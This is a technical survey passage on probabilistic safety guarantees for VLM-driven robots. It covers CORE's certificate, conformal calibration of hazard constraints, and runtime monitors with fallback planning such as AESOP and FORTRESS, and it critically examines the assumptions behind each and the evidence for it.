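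The robot must take enough observations to keep the expected value at or below c(δ − γ)/ℓ. Here δ is the total risk the engineer accepts, and γ is the part set aside for contexts where the detection function is wrong. By the theorem, the probability of ever entering an unsafe region is then at most δ.

The proof relies on Ville's inequality, which applies to a quantity that is never negative and whose expected next value is never higher than its current one. The probability that such a quantity ever reaches a level λ is at most its starting value divided by λ. For example, a gambler who starts with €1, plays only fair games and can't borrow has at most a 10% chance of ever holding €10.

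For CORE, the starting value is at most c(δ − γ)/ℓ, and the level that corresponds to entering an unsafe region is c/ℓ. Dividing the first by the second gives a bound of δ − γ, and adding γ for the excluded contexts brings it to δ. This sum has the same form as the bound at the start of the section, but both terms now describe perception failures.

### One look, two looks and correlated looks

Suppose an engineer accepts a total risk of δ = 10% and reserves a third of it (γ ≈ 3.3%) for contexts where detection fails. The chance of missing a hazard in all the other contexts can then be at most 6.7%.

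With a detection rate of 85%, the chance of a miss in one look is 15%, which is too high. With two independent looks, the chance of missing both times is 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2.3%, which meets the limit. If the looks are fully correlated, so that a model that misses once misses every time, the chance stays at 15% no matter how many looks it takes.

Real cases probably lie between these extremes, and γ is meant to account for them. If the VLM never detects the hazard in 10% of contexts and detects it in 94% of looks in the rest, its average is again 85%. Two looks then leave a 10.3% chance of a miss, and more looks can't reduce it below 10%. A correct γ would be at least 10%, which leaves nothing for other errors if δ is 0.1. Independent errors could produce the same 85% average on separate images, so an engineer would need several images from each approach to the same hazard to tell the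 two situations apart.

The full condition is slightly stricter than a limit on misses because it also counts hazards the robot detects late. The table shows a simplified version of the appendix's calculation, in which the robot heads straight for a hazard 4 m away and takes three independent looks, each with a 75% chance of detecting it.

| Outcome | Probability | Inverse distance | Contribution to the average |
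|---|---|---|---|
| Detected at 4 m | 75% | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Detected at 2.7 m | 18.8% | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Detected at 1.3 m | 4.7% | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Never detected | 1.6% | 10 | 0.16 |

The average is 0.44. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0, the limit is 1, so this approach passes. If the robot has time for only two looks, at 4 m and 2 m, the average rises to 0.90. That is still within the limit of 1, but it exceeds the limit of 0.67 that applies when γ is a third of δ. A smaller ℓ could make the certificate hold, but only narrowly, because two looks miss the hazard 6.3% of the time and the allowance is 6.7%.

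### Checking the assumptions

Ravichandran and colleagues report a certificate at δ = 0.1, which means the robot should complete at least 90% of trajectories safely. The settings used to obtain this certificate differ in several places from those in the theorem, the main text or the working robot.

| Assumption | Stated in the theorem or main text | Used in the calculation or on the robot |
|---|---|---|
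| Allowance γ for contexts where detection fails | A third of δ | Zero |
| Maximum sensing distance D | Much larger than the initial safe radius of 4 m | 4 m |
| Time per VLM answer | About 3 s in the calculation | 4.37 s on average |
| Detection close to the hazard | More likely as the robot gets closer | Depth data within 3 m discarded |
| Effect of a detection | One correct observation is enough | The map needs a majority of unsafe points |

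Setting γ to zero matters most. This assumes that the detection rate is the same in every context, which the appendix calls "not conservative". Without that assumption, Ravichandran and colleagues offer a certificate of 75%, which they describe as trivial. This figure is for the case where CORE fails in a quarter of contexts and works perfectly in the others. The increase from 75% to 90% therefore depends on independence between looks, which the paper doesn't measure.

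The team made the calibration more cautious by lowering the VLM's measured accuracy on unsafe areas from 85% to 75% to allow for the small sample. But many of the 100 test images probably resembled one another, so they contain less information than 100 unrelated images would. The 85% also excludes grounding errors because it covers only the VLM's written predicates.

CORE's majority count can also require more than one detection. If three looks contribute the same number of points and each is right 75% of the time, at least two must be right for the map to include the hazard. The chance of failure is then 15.6%, compared with 1.6% if one detection were enough. The calculation assumes that one is enough, so it may greatly understate the chance of missing a hazard.

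The discarded depth data is a separate problem. In the calculation, the robot keeps looking as it drives from 4 m to the hazard, but the real system can add nothing to the map during the last 3 m. The usable band, from 7 to 3 m, is also 4 m deep, so the robot might get as many looks there if the hazard is visible from that far away. Checking this would take a separate calculation, with detection rates measured at those distances. The theorem also requires a detection function that decreases with distance, so a function that is zero within 3 m would have to be zero everywhere.

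### One approach or a whole working life

The theorem bounds the probability that the robot will ever enter an unsafe region, but the certificate applies to only one trajectory. The difference is large for a robot that works every day, because it follows many trajectories.

Ravichandran and colleagues note that their proof resembles the one in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023), which uses Ville's inequality to bound the chance that random disturbances push a robot out of its safe set within a given number of steps. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) explains that this bound rises towards 1 as the number of steps grows. This is reasonable because each step brings another chance of a bad disturbance.

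CORE's bound doesn't grow with time because new observations are supposed to offset the robot's movement. Keeping the expected inverse distance low at each moment limits the risk at that moment, but small risks at many moments can add up. Ville's inequality requires the stronger condition that the inverse distance isn't expected to rise from one step to the next, given everything that has happened so far. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this condition may not hold when the value is below its limit, but maintain that it holds for the controllers in their calculation.

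The condition is demanding because the distance to the nearest undetected hazard can drop suddenly, for example from 20 m to 3 m when the robot turns into a new corridor. If the robot then meets ten hazards and misses each one independently with a probability of 1.6%, the figure for three looks, the chance that it misses at least one is about 15%. This exceeds the 10% that the theorem, as worded, would allow for all time, so it is safer to read the certificate as covering one approach to one hazard.

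### Testing a 90% certificate

Ravichandran and colleagues compare the certificate with their simulated trials, in which CORE prevented 28 of 30 unsafe tasks (93%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 78 to 99%). These results are compatible with the certificate, but also with a true success rate of 80%. On the real robot, CORE succeeded in 13 of 15 trials, which gives an interval of roughly 60 to 98%.

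Confirming a success rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence would take 29 independent trials with no failures, or 61 with at most two failures. CORE's five repeats of six tasks don't count as 30 independent trials. A better test would use 61 different hazards in different places.

The 90% success rate is per dangerous approach, because the nominal controller headed for the hazard in every unsafe task. Most trips through a hospital corridor involve no such approach, so the failure rate per trip would be lower. But 90% is still a weak guarantee, since a robot that headed for a hazard five times a day would enter an unsafe region about once every two days.

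### Forms a guarantee can take

An engineer could honestly make three claims about the arm with the mug, each requiring different evidence: "The arm will not hit itself or exceed its joint limits. If the column on the map covers the real laptop, the mug will not pass over it. On desks like those we tested, the column covers the laptop at least 95% of the time."

The sentence about the column is a conditional guarantee. The barrier proof fully supports it, provided the robot follows its commands and the optimisation has a solution. It doesn't show how often its condition holds, but it helps engineers locate faults. If coffee lands on the keyboard and the log shows that the arm satisfied the column constraint, the engineer can check the rule, the name and the region rather than the controller.

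The 95% is a probabilistic guarantee that is meaningful only for a stated population. The engineer has to specify which rooms, objects, lighting and tasks it covers, and whether it applies to each constraint, each scene or each hour of work. With ten constraints in a scene, 99% per constraint becomes about 90% for the scene. The guarantee also applies to only one version of the system, since a new VLM or camera can change the error rate. The number can't be derived from control theory, so it has to come from labelled cases. Conformal prediction can turn those cases into a threshold with a chosen error rate.

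Joint limits and self-collision avoidance belong to a small fixed core of rules that hold whatever the VLM returns. Brunke and colleagues' filter suits this approach because it keeps the barriers for these rules separate from the semantic ones. The self-collision barriers use spheres placed along the arm. Like the joint limits, they depend on the joint angles and the known shape of the robot, so LLM or camera errors cannot affect them.

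Avoiding collisions with the surroundings can also belong to the core, but its guarantee is weaker. In Brunke and colleagues' filter, the LLM can change how fast the arm may approach an object, but it can't move the collision boundary. The filter still doesn't protect objects that the depth camera fails to register or that move after the software has built its static map. Every guarantee about a physical robot depends on its sensors and motors, so "unconditional" here means independent of the language model.

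The core rules also need protection from the semantic rules. If all barriers have equal priority, a spurious semantic constraint could leave no permitted command, and the filter could then no longer enforce the collision barriers. Allowing slack only in the semantic rules avoids this. Another option is to run a second filter, with only the core rules, on the output of the first. A wrong answer from the LLM could then stop the arm or let it spill the coffee, but it couldn't make the arm hit itself.

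An engineer can move some semantic hazards into the core by using rules that don't depend on recognising anything. Limiting the tilt of every held object to 10° protects full cups without identifying them, and a low speed limit everywhere reduces the harm to people the system fails to detect. These rules are unnecessary most of the time, and they would prevent the arm from pouring a drink and make it carry a dry sponge as carefully as a mug. That may be acceptable for a robot that only clears tables, but not for one that has to cook.

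## Calibrating inferred constraints with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled cases to set a threshold that new cases will violate no more often than a chosen rate. It works even if the model's confidence values are badly wrong, because only their order matters. But it assumes that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones, and a moving robot can easily break that assumption.

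### From ranks to a threshold

Suppose an engineer has 99 labelled hazards, such as a cup of water held near a laptop. For each one, the VLM gives a probability p that the correct constraint applies. The engineer computes a nonconformity score, s = 1 − p, which is high when the VLM gives the correct constraint a low probability.

A new hazard will also have a score. Assume that all 100 scores are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order. Independent cases from one source have this property. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the 95th smallest of the 99 calibration scores only if it ranks 96th or higher, which has a probability of 5 in 100. For N cases and a permitted miss rate ε, the same argument gives

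k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

P(s_new ≤ s_(k)) ≥ 1 − ε

where s_(k) is the k-th smallest calibration score and the brackets mean rounding up. If the 95th smallest score is 0.8, the software has to add every constraint to which the VLM gives a probability of at least 20%.

This version is called split conformal prediction because the engineer develops the system on one part of the data and calibrates it on another. The model, the prompt and the formula for the score must be fixed before calibration. Brunke and colleagues adjusted their prompt on their validation data, so they could not reuse those cases for calibration.

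The derivation uses only real hazards, so it puts no limit on spurious constraints. The 5% miss rate is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With 99 cases, about one set in 20 produces a threshold with a true miss rate above 9%.

### Dividing the permitted misses

If a scene needs five constraints, the engineer may want at most a 5% chance of missing any of them. Allowing a 1% chance of missing each one is enough, because the chance of missing any is at most the sum of the individual chances. But with 99 cases, going from 5% to 1% raises k from 95 to 99, which makes the threshold the largest score. If the lowest probability the VLM gave any of the 99 hazards was 2%, the software has to add every constraint at or above 2%.

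With ten constraints, each is allowed a miss rate of 0.5%, and k = ⌈99.5⌉ = 100. There is no 100th calibration score, so the threshold is infinite and the software must forbid every combination of object and relation. The lowest miss rate that N calibration cases can support is 1/(N + 1), so a rate of 0.5% requires at least 199 cases.

The engineer can avoid dividing the 5% error rate among hazards by scoring whole scenes. Each scene's score is the highest among its hazards, and a threshold set at the 95th smallest of 99 scene scores covers all the hazards in a new scene at least 95% of the time. This holds however the hazards within a scene depend on each other. But someone has to label every hazard in each scene, and one difficult hazard determines the whole scene's score.

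### Calibrating the model's verdict

A driving simulator can provide many labelled examples because it can show whether a planned path would have ended in a collision. Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) used one to calibrate two open VLMs, Qwen3-VL-8B and Cosmos-Reason2-8B, in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. Each VLM received a view from the front of the car with the planned path drawn on it and judged whether the path was safe. A path was labelled unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds caused a collision. The monitor was allowed to miss up to 10% of unsafe paths.

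The team made three additions to the basic method. First, they calibrated safe and unsafe paths separately, because most paths are safe and an average over both can hide many missed collisions. In their test set, 16% of the frames were unsafe, so a monitor with an overall error rate of 10% could miss more than 60% of the unsafe frames. Second, they replaced the VLM's stated verdict with a probability from a simple classifier trained on the VLM's internal representation of the image. Third, they adjusted the threshold for each image by giving more weight to similar calibration images. This weighting alone would break the guarantee, so they restored it with a correction from separate calibration data.

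The table shows results for 15,321 frames from scenarios held out from calibration. The last three rows show results for versions of the full method with one part changed in each.

| Method | Unsafe paths flagged (Qwen / Cosmos) | Safe paths flagged (Qwen / Cosmos) |
|---|---|---|
| VLM's own verdict, uncalibrated | 4.6% / 39.1% | 0.3% / 1.9% |
| Full method | 89.6% / 88.4% | 51.8% / 44.5% |
| One correction for both labels | 70.9% / 66.7% | 15.4% / 11.9% |
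| No localisation | 77.5% / 80.5% | 27.7% / 30.4% |
| VLM's own probabilities as scores | 99.2% / 99.6% | 95.6% / 99.0% |

The full method came close to its 90% target, but with Qwen about three of every four alarms were false. With the VLM's own probabilities as scores, the monitor flagged almost everything. Calibration only sets the threshold on the score, so it can't separate safe cases from unsafe ones when their scores are similar.

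In the row without localisation, separate thresholds flagged about 80% of unsafe paths. They would have flagged about 90% if the calibration and test frames had been exchangeable, so the new scenarios must have differed from the old ones enough that the guarantee no longer held. Localisation made up the difference here, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it will, and Marques and colleagues report that the results are sensitive to the localisation settings.

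They suggest extending the method to semantic violations, such as failing to yield, but note that reliable labels would be hard to obtain. A simulator can detect a collision, but a person has to decide whether it was acceptable to carry a mug past a laptop.

### Calibrating the size of a region

For the laptop's column, the useful score is how far the software would have to enlarge the detected region to cover the real object. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) calibrated this distance for a walking robot that had to avoid chairs. They used a pretrained detector, 3DETR, to draw boxes around the chairs in a set of simulated rooms, then compared those boxes with the true ones.

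A detector may do well from the viewpoints in its calibration data and badly from others. Enlarging the boxes changes the robot's route, which takes it to new viewpoints where the calibration may no longer hold. Dixit and colleagues therefore gave each room a single score, the smallest enlargement that would cover every chair from every viewpoint in a fixed sample. The result doesn't depend on the robot's route as long as the planner uses those viewpoints.

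The target was safety in at least 85% of new rooms, with 99% confidence that the particular calibration set used would meet it. With 400 rooms in that set, reaching that confidence requires calibrating for a miss rate of about 11% instead of 15%.

The resulting margin was 0.73 m on each side of a box, so a chair half a metre wide got a box almost 2 m wide. A baseline that averaged errors over viewpoints gave a margin of only 0.02 m. The robot shrinks the large boxes as it moves, since they would otherwise soon block a room. If the enlarged boxes from each view cover the real chairs, the overlap between views does too, so the software treats floor as occupied only if every view so far has marked it as occupied.

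In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot had no collisions and reached its goal slightly less often than the baselines. The team also tested both methods on a real four-legged Unitree Go1, in 30 arrangements of four to eight chairs. The robot was safe in 90% of trials with the larger margin. With the 0.02 m margin, it mistook part of a chair for free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them.

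These results show the value of calibrating for the worst viewpoint. They only weakly confirm the 85%, because 27 safe trials out of 30 are compatible with a true rate from about 73% to 98%. The calibration rooms were also simulated, and the derivation does not ensure that real rooms are exchangeable with them. The guarantee covers only static obstacles.

A semantic filter could calibrate its columns in the same way, but the margin would have to come from labelled examples of laptops on desks. If the margin were close to 73 cm, the column would cover most of a desk until further views shrank it.

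### Calibrating the translation of a sentence

A filter that checks actions against temporal logic needs each spoken rule translated into a formula. For example, "Never pick up crate 8" becomes "always not (pick up crate 8)". *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM to build the formula one symbol at a time. It samples each symbol from GPT-4o ten times and measures confidence by the share of identical answers. When GPT-4o is uncertain, it repeats the process with a second model, DeepSeek V3.

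An early mistake changes all later questions, so the steps are not exchangeable. The team therefore gave each sentence one score, based on the lowest confidence either model assigned to any correct symbol in the formula. The calibrated threshold determines which symbols remain possible at each step. If the first model leaves several, the software keeps only those that both models allow. If more than one still remains, a person chooses.

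The team calibrated on 200 sentences, tested on 20 others, and repeated this ten times with new random draws.

| Target | Correct, familiar kinds of task | Sentences needing a person | Correct, new kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.44% | 0% | 79.5% |
| 97% | 96.77% | 2.5% | 80.5% |
| 99% | 99.24% | 4% | 84.5% |

On familiar tasks, which involved moving objects and taking pictures, the results were close to the targets. In a separate comparison, always taking GPT-4o's most frequent answer gave 87.4%. At the 99% target, adding the second model cut the share of sentences that needed a person from 36.5% to 4%.

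The new tasks included relaying messages and answering people's questions. Calibration on the old tasks no longer achieved the target rate, and raising the target from 95% to 99% increased the actual rate by only 5 percentage points. Requests for help rose only from 4% to 6% of sentences at the 99% target, so an operator would have had little warning that the translations had become less reliable.

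Whether a translation counts as correct also depends on who labelled the sentences. One instruction told the robot to avoid region 5 until it reached street 4 "while" making a delivery. The delivery could start at any time, or only after the robot has reached the street. Under the dataset's labels, the first reading is correct and the second is an error. If a user means the second, a calibrated translator will give the wrong translation with high confidence.

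### Learning the region from stop signals

People can often recognise unsafe behaviour without being able to state the rule it breaks. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) therefore show a person recordings or simulations of the robot and ask only for a stop signal when it becomes unsafe. The software records the robot's state at each stop.

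In its simplest version, the method draws a ball of radius r around every recorded state and treats the union of the balls as the unsafe region. To choose r, it measures the distance from each recorded state to its nearest neighbour among the others and takes the k-th smallest of these. With 25 stops and a permitted miss rate of 20%, k is ⌈20.8⌉, or 21. Feldman and colleagues prove that the same 25 stops can both define the region and calibrate it. Stops are rare, and splitting them between the two tasks would raise the lowest miss rate the data can support, which is 1/26, or 3.8%, when all 25 are used.

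Their preferred version also uses states that the person allowed. It subtracts the distance to the nearest allowed state from the distance to the nearest unsafe one, which shrinks the unsafe region near allowed states. This reduced false alarms without changing the guarantee.

In one test, a drone had to fly through a gate using camera images. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights and stopped the 45 that seemed likely to miss the gate. The software learned from 30 of the stopped flights and 100 safe ones, then judged the rest. Over 20 random splits of the data, the average share of stopped flights that the software failed to flag stayed below the chosen limit for every image encoding tested. The test shows that the method can learn one person's judgement in one room from a few dozen examples.

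The guarantee applies to the policy that the person watched, and making the robot avoid the learned region changes that policy. Feldman and colleagues showed this with a simulated drone whose planner had no information about four obstacles and crashed in 52% of flights. When they made the planner avoid the region at all times, it still crashed in 32%. Because the planner avoided the region, the remaining crashes all happened outside it, and they clustered at the corners of obstacles.

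A barrier filter works like this constrained planner, so a calibrated region doesn't give the filtered robot the same miss rate. The team's alternative didn't change the planner's behaviour until its predicted path entered the region, then steered the robot towards a recorded safe flight. This keeps the calibration valid up to the first alarm. Crashes fell to 14%, and those that remained show that the robot can fail to escape even when the alarm is timely.

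### Video frames and whole episodes

A camera can record thousands of images in an hour, but consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. A VLM that misreads a wall in 100 frames in a row has effectively made one mistake. Marques and colleagues' 40,455 frames came from 90 drives in 30 scenarios, and they acknowledge that the correlation between frames breaks exchangeability. If each scenario counted as one case, conformal prediction could not guarantee a miss rate below 1/31, or about 3%, even with all 30 used for calibration.

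*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) measured what happens when software does not account for this problem. It studied agents that follow written directions through photographs of real buildings, choosing the next viewpoint at each step. Conformal prediction gives the agent a set of possible moves that should contain the correct one. KnowNo, an earlier method for robot planners, uses the size of such a set to decide when to ask for help.

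ENCP gives each calibration route one score, the highest among its steps. If a new route's highest score is below the threshold, the rest are too, so the guarantee covers the whole route regardless of its length. Only the routes, not the steps within them, have to be exchangeable. ENCP also divides each score by a number that grows as the agent's confidence falls, which allows more moves at uncertain steps. The guarantee doesn't depend on this adjustment.

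With a 90% target, the usual method of pooling all steps covered 85.4% of the correct moves for an agent called DUET in unfamiliar buildings, with an average of 2.6 moves per set. ENCP covered 96.5%, but its sets averaged 6.7 moves. A filter that calibrated its constraints by episode would similarly produce more spurious constraints, because the worst moment of each episode sets the threshold for every other moment.

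The stricter measure is the share of routes on which the set contained the correct move at every step. When Feliren and colleagues randomly split routes from the same buildings between calibration and testing, this share was within 0.2 percentage points of the target on average. It fell below the target in five of six combinations of agent and dataset when they calibrated in some buildings and tested in others.

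### Different scenes and new places

Even if the calibration is valid, coverage holds only on average. Suppose a VLM misses 1% of hazards in well-lit scenes and 41% in dim ones. If a tenth of scenes are dim, the average miss rate is 5%, but it is much higher for someone who uses the robot mostly in dim light.

Calibrating well-lit and dim scenes separately gives each group its own guarantee. Each group needs enough labelled hazards, at least 19 for a 5% miss rate, and the dim group's threshold will cause many more false alarms. Feldman and colleagues suggest doing the same for people who disagree about safety. The software can learn a separate unsafe region for each person and keep the robot out of all these regions, which protects everyone but leaves the robot less room.

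Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee the miss rate for every individual scene from finite data. Localised calibration is a compromise that assumes similar scenes are similarly difficult. In Marques and colleagues' tests with Qwen, adding localisation increased the proportion of unsafe paths caught by 12 percentage points, but it also raised the false alarm rate by 24 points.

A new place can add hazards that the calibration data don't contain. Feldman and colleagues calculate how much coverage this can cost:

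P(region covers a new error) ≥ 1 − ε − (2d − d²)N/(N + 1)

Their paper prints the inequality sign reversed, but its conclusions require the direction shown here. The distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of unsafe states under the old and new conditions. If a new type of hazard makes up a tenth of all failures, d is at most 0.1. With 25 cases, a 5% miss rate could then rise to 23%.

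In their simulation, the miss rate rose sharply when the drone began to hit obstacles that were absent from the calibration data. It stayed near 5% when a quarter of the calibration flights had started on the same side of the room as those obstacles. Including every important type of hazard in the calibration data therefore matters more than matching exactly how often each occurs.

If the new conditions differ in a known way, the software can give more weight to calibration cases that resemble them. The engineer then has to estimate how much more common each kind of scene has become. Robust versions of conformal prediction instead cover every set of conditions within a chosen distance of the original, but they produce larger regions or more options.

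Online calibration adjusts the threshold while the robot works. The software makes the threshold more cautious after a miss and relaxes it slightly after a series of correct answers. This controls the error rate over a long run, which is a weaker guarantee than a limit on the chance of error in the next case. The method suits predictions of where a person will walk, because the robot sees a second later whether the prediction was right. If the model misses the rule against carrying a mug over a laptop, the robot usually gets no such signal. The mug may pass over the keyboard many times before anything spills, and the software would count each pass as a success and relax the threshold further.

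### Hazards that the model never proposes

A threshold can only accept or reject candidates that exist. If the laptop is missing from the map, the software never queries the VLM about it, so it has no probability to compare with the threshold. Enlarging the boxes around other objects doesn't help either.

An engineer can include hazards that the system missed in the calibration by giving them an infinite score. With 99 labelled hazards and a 5% limit, the threshold is the 95th smallest score, which stays finite if the system missed four of them. A fifth miss makes the threshold infinite, because no finite threshold can guarantee 95% coverage. If the engineer leaves the missed hazards out because they have no score to record, the threshold looks reasonable, but the guarantee covers only hazards that the system detected.

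Sundarsingh and colleagues handled this properly by giving a sentence the worst possible score when a model never proposed a correct symbol. In most of their errors on the new tasks, the right symbol was still missing from one or both models' sets.

In Kassab and colleagues' tests of 3D maps, 8% or more of objects were missing. If hazards were missing as often, no threshold could bring the miss rate down to 5%. The engineer would need a better detector or a rule that doesn't depend on recognition, such as a tilt limit for every held object.

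## Vision-language models as runtime monitors that trigger a fallback

Some systems use the vision-language model as a runtime monitor, because a hazard that the safety filter has no constraint for can still make a scene look unusual. When the model flags a situation as abnormal, the robot switches from its task to a fallback such as stopping, retreating or landing. The model doesn't have to specify a region to avoid or a distance to keep, but the robot stays safe only if the alarm comes in time and the fallback is itself safe.

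### From one slow model to two speeds

Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic anomaly detection with large language models*, looked for scenes in which every component works but the combination of objects is misleading. For example, a self-driving car on a motorway may correctly detect traffic lights being carried by a truck, and then brake for them. The team gave an LLM a list of the detected objects and asked it whether anything in the scene could lead to unsafe behaviour. This method needs no recordings of past failures, but the list must include the relations between objects, since "truck, traffic light" also describes an ordinary junction.

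An LLM that reasons in writing is too slow to check every camera image. *Real-time anomaly detection and reactive planning with large language models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) therefore presents AESOP, which splits the work between two models. A fast embedding model turns each observation into a vector, which the software compares with stored vectors from normal operation. If none is close enough, the software raises an alarm. Unusual scenes are often harmless, so a slower LLM decides whether the anomaly matters and which fallback to use. A dangerous scene that resembles normal operation raises no alarm, so the LLM never checks it.

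### Keeping every fallback within reach

While the LLM is answering, the robot keeps moving, and it could move out of reach of the fallback that the LLM is about to choose. AESOP's predictive controller prevents this by planning for the delay. In outline, it works like this at every control step:

1. The controller plans one trajectory for the task and one for each fallback, such as landing on roof A or roof B. Every fallback trajectory has to end in a region where the robot can remain safely.
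2. All the trajectories must begin with the same command, because the robot issues that command before the next anomaly check.
3. The fallback trajectories must also stay identical for as long as the LLM may take to answer. Only then may they separate.
4. The robot executes the first command, and the fast detector checks the new observation.
5. Without an alarm, the controller plans again. After an alarm, the robot leaves the task trajectory and follows the shared part of the fallback trajectories while the LLM answers.
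6. The robot then takes the branch that the LLM chose, or resumes the task if the LLM judged the anomaly harmless.

The third step accounts for the slow model. Suppose a drone is midway between two roofs that are 80 m apart, flies at 5 m/s and has to land within 10 s. It can reach either roof in 8 s, but if it hovers for 3 s while the LLM chooses, landing takes 11 s. Flying towards one roof during the wait would put the other further out of reach. A controller that planned each landing separately would not detect this problem. AESOP's controller would find no valid set of trajectories and would have to keep the drone from getting into this position. With roofs 60 m apart, the wait and the flight take 9 s, so the drone can wait for the LLM and still land in time.

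If the controller finds no new set of trajectories at some step, the software can treat this as an alarm and follow the previous set, whose shared part is still long enough for the vision-language model to answer once. The guarantee holds only if the model of the robot is accurate, the alarm comes while the fallbacks are still reachable, the answer arrives within the allotted time, and the chosen fallback is in fact safe. The controller keeps fallbacks reachable without checking that they are safe, so one of them could be a burning roof.

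### FORTRESS

AESOP's fallback goals are set by hand, and its planner doesn't check for semantic hazards on the way to them. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a system called FORTRESS. It does its slow reasoning before any alarm occurs and stores the results.

An engineer first describes general fallback strategies, such as "empty flat roofs". During normal operation, the VLM Molmo points to matching places in the camera image, and the system uses depth data to convert these pixels into 3D goals. A second model receives a description of the environment, with an image if it can process one, and lists failure modes in a few words each, such as "high temperature" or "worker injury". On the team's drone, Molmo took 5.8 s on average, and listing the failure modes took 4 to 16 s depending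 on the model.

An embedding model then turns the failure modes into costs that the software can compute quickly. For a failure mode φ and a description of the objects near a position x, the software calculates

s(x) = 1 − cos(angle between the two embedding vectors)

so a smaller s means that the description is closer to the failure mode. To set the threshold Δ, the software calculates s for descriptions of scenes known to be safe. With 100 such descriptions and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, Δ is the sixth-smallest value, which leaves five of them below it. The cost is

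θ(x) = Δ − s(x)

and the software treats x as hazardous if θ is positive. Suppose Δ is 0.40 for "worker injury". A ladder with s = 0.45 has a cost of −0.05, so the robot may approach it. A person on a ladder with s = 0.33 has a cost of 0.07, so the robot must keep its distance.

This calibration uses only safe scenes, so it limits false alarms but not missed hazards. The limit applies to each failure mode separately, so with ten modes and a 5% limit each, the software could flag up to half of all safe scenes.

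After an alarm, FORTRESS searches for a path that leads to a stored goal and keeps every cost function, including the one for collisions, at or below zero. Its planner grows a tree of short path segments in random directions and discards any that enter a hazardous area. If no path reaches the goal, the planner tries another goal or strategy, and the software can log which hazard blocked the path.

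Ganai and colleagues prove that the robot will stay far enough from hazards even when it follows the path imperfectly. Suppose a drone must stay at least 1.5 m from hazards and may stray 10 cm from its plan. If the planner keeps every waypoint 1.7 m away, it can join them with straight segments of up to 1.15 m, because the midpoint of such a segment is still 1.6 m from the hazard. The proof does not cover hazards that the object detector or the embedding model misses.

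### How well the embeddings recognise hazards

The team tested the costs on a four-legged ANYmal robot in a room under construction. The hazards included cables, caution tape, a simulated chemical spill and a person on a ladder. For comparison, they gave the same scene descriptions to models that judged directly whether the scene was safe.

| Method | Hazards caught | Safe scenes passed | Balanced accuracy |
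|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 82% | 98% | 90% |
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 59% | 87% | 73% |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 51% | 82% | 66% |
| o3-mini, asked directly | 95% | 80% | 87% |
| o4-mini, asked directly | 100% | 70% | 85% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 89% | 40% | 64% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the first two columns. By this measure FORTRESS was the most accurate method, but its best version missed 18% of hazards, while o4-mini missed none. The result depended on the embedding model. Voyage AI's model was best on synthetic descriptions of scenes around boats, OpenAI's on those around road vehicles, and Qwen2 on the ANYmal. An engineer would have to find out which embedding model works in a given place before relying on it.

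The embeddings' main advantage is speed. Computing the costs took 11 ms on the drone, while o3-mini and o4-mini took around 3 s to judge a single scene, and a planner has to check many positions. Planning the path took another 1.3 s. The proof starts from the robot's position when the alarm is raised, so the robot needs another safe behaviour, such as hovering, until the plan is ready.

In the CARLA driving simulator, a simulated drone had to land on city roofs, some of which held people, cars or fire engines. FORTRESS produced safe plans in more than 90% of cases, and failed when every roof had something unsafe on it. For comparison, the team also adapted two earlier systems and gave them the same VLM goals. AESOP's planner avoided collisions but flew the drone close to a rooftop party and a fire engine. A version of Santos and colleagues' system that kept 4 m from every detected object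 often found no path.

In the hardware test, a real drone chose among model buildings and landed on a roof garden, avoiding a fire, a construction site and a rooftop car park. A motion-capture system supplied its position. The test shows that the parts work together in hardware, but Ganai and colleagues report no success rate over repeated flights. They also assume that a separate monitor raises the alarm, so their results don't measure how often a robot would start the fallback when it should.

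### Monitors for manipulation policies

Much of the work on monitors for robot arms with learned policies is about detecting when the policy is failing at its task. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, which combines two detectors for different kinds of failure.

The first, STAC, detects erratic behaviour. Many policies predict a sequence of actions, execute the first few and then predict a new sequence, so successive predictions overlap in time. STAC samples several action sequences at each prediction and measures how much their distribution changes in the overlap. If a policy plans to close a box from the left and then from the right, the difference is large. A threshold separates normal variation from erratic behaviour. The method needs no examples of failure.

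A policy can also fail while acting consistently, for example by repeatedly pushing against a stuck lid. STAC would not detect this, so Sentinel also uses a VLM to check whether the robot is making progress on the task. The VLM can be slower because a stalled task usually leaves more time to react than an erratic motion.

In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) instead detect failures from the policy's own internal vectors. They trained a small network on these vectors using episodes labelled only as successes or failures. The network learns to score at least one moment in each failed episode higher than any moment in a successful one. It also learns to keep the score higher after its sharpest rise than before it, so it can locate the start of a failure without labels for individual steps.

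The team compared their detector, Hide-and-Seek, with Qwen3-VL-8B on simulated tasks performed by the policy OpenVLA. At each moment, the VLM examined the images so far, and an episode counted as failed if the VLM judged it a failure even once.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-Seek | 84% | 0.001 s |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71% | 2.343 s |

Part of this gap may come from the rule for combining the VLM's judgements. Even a low rate of false alarms per image adds up over a long episode, so the VLM may flag many successful episodes. Requiring several failure judgements in a row would reduce these false alarms. The VLM also received no training on the policy's failures. STAC, which needs no failure data either, reached about 64% in the same setting, although it had to be adapted because OpenVLA predicts only one action at a time.

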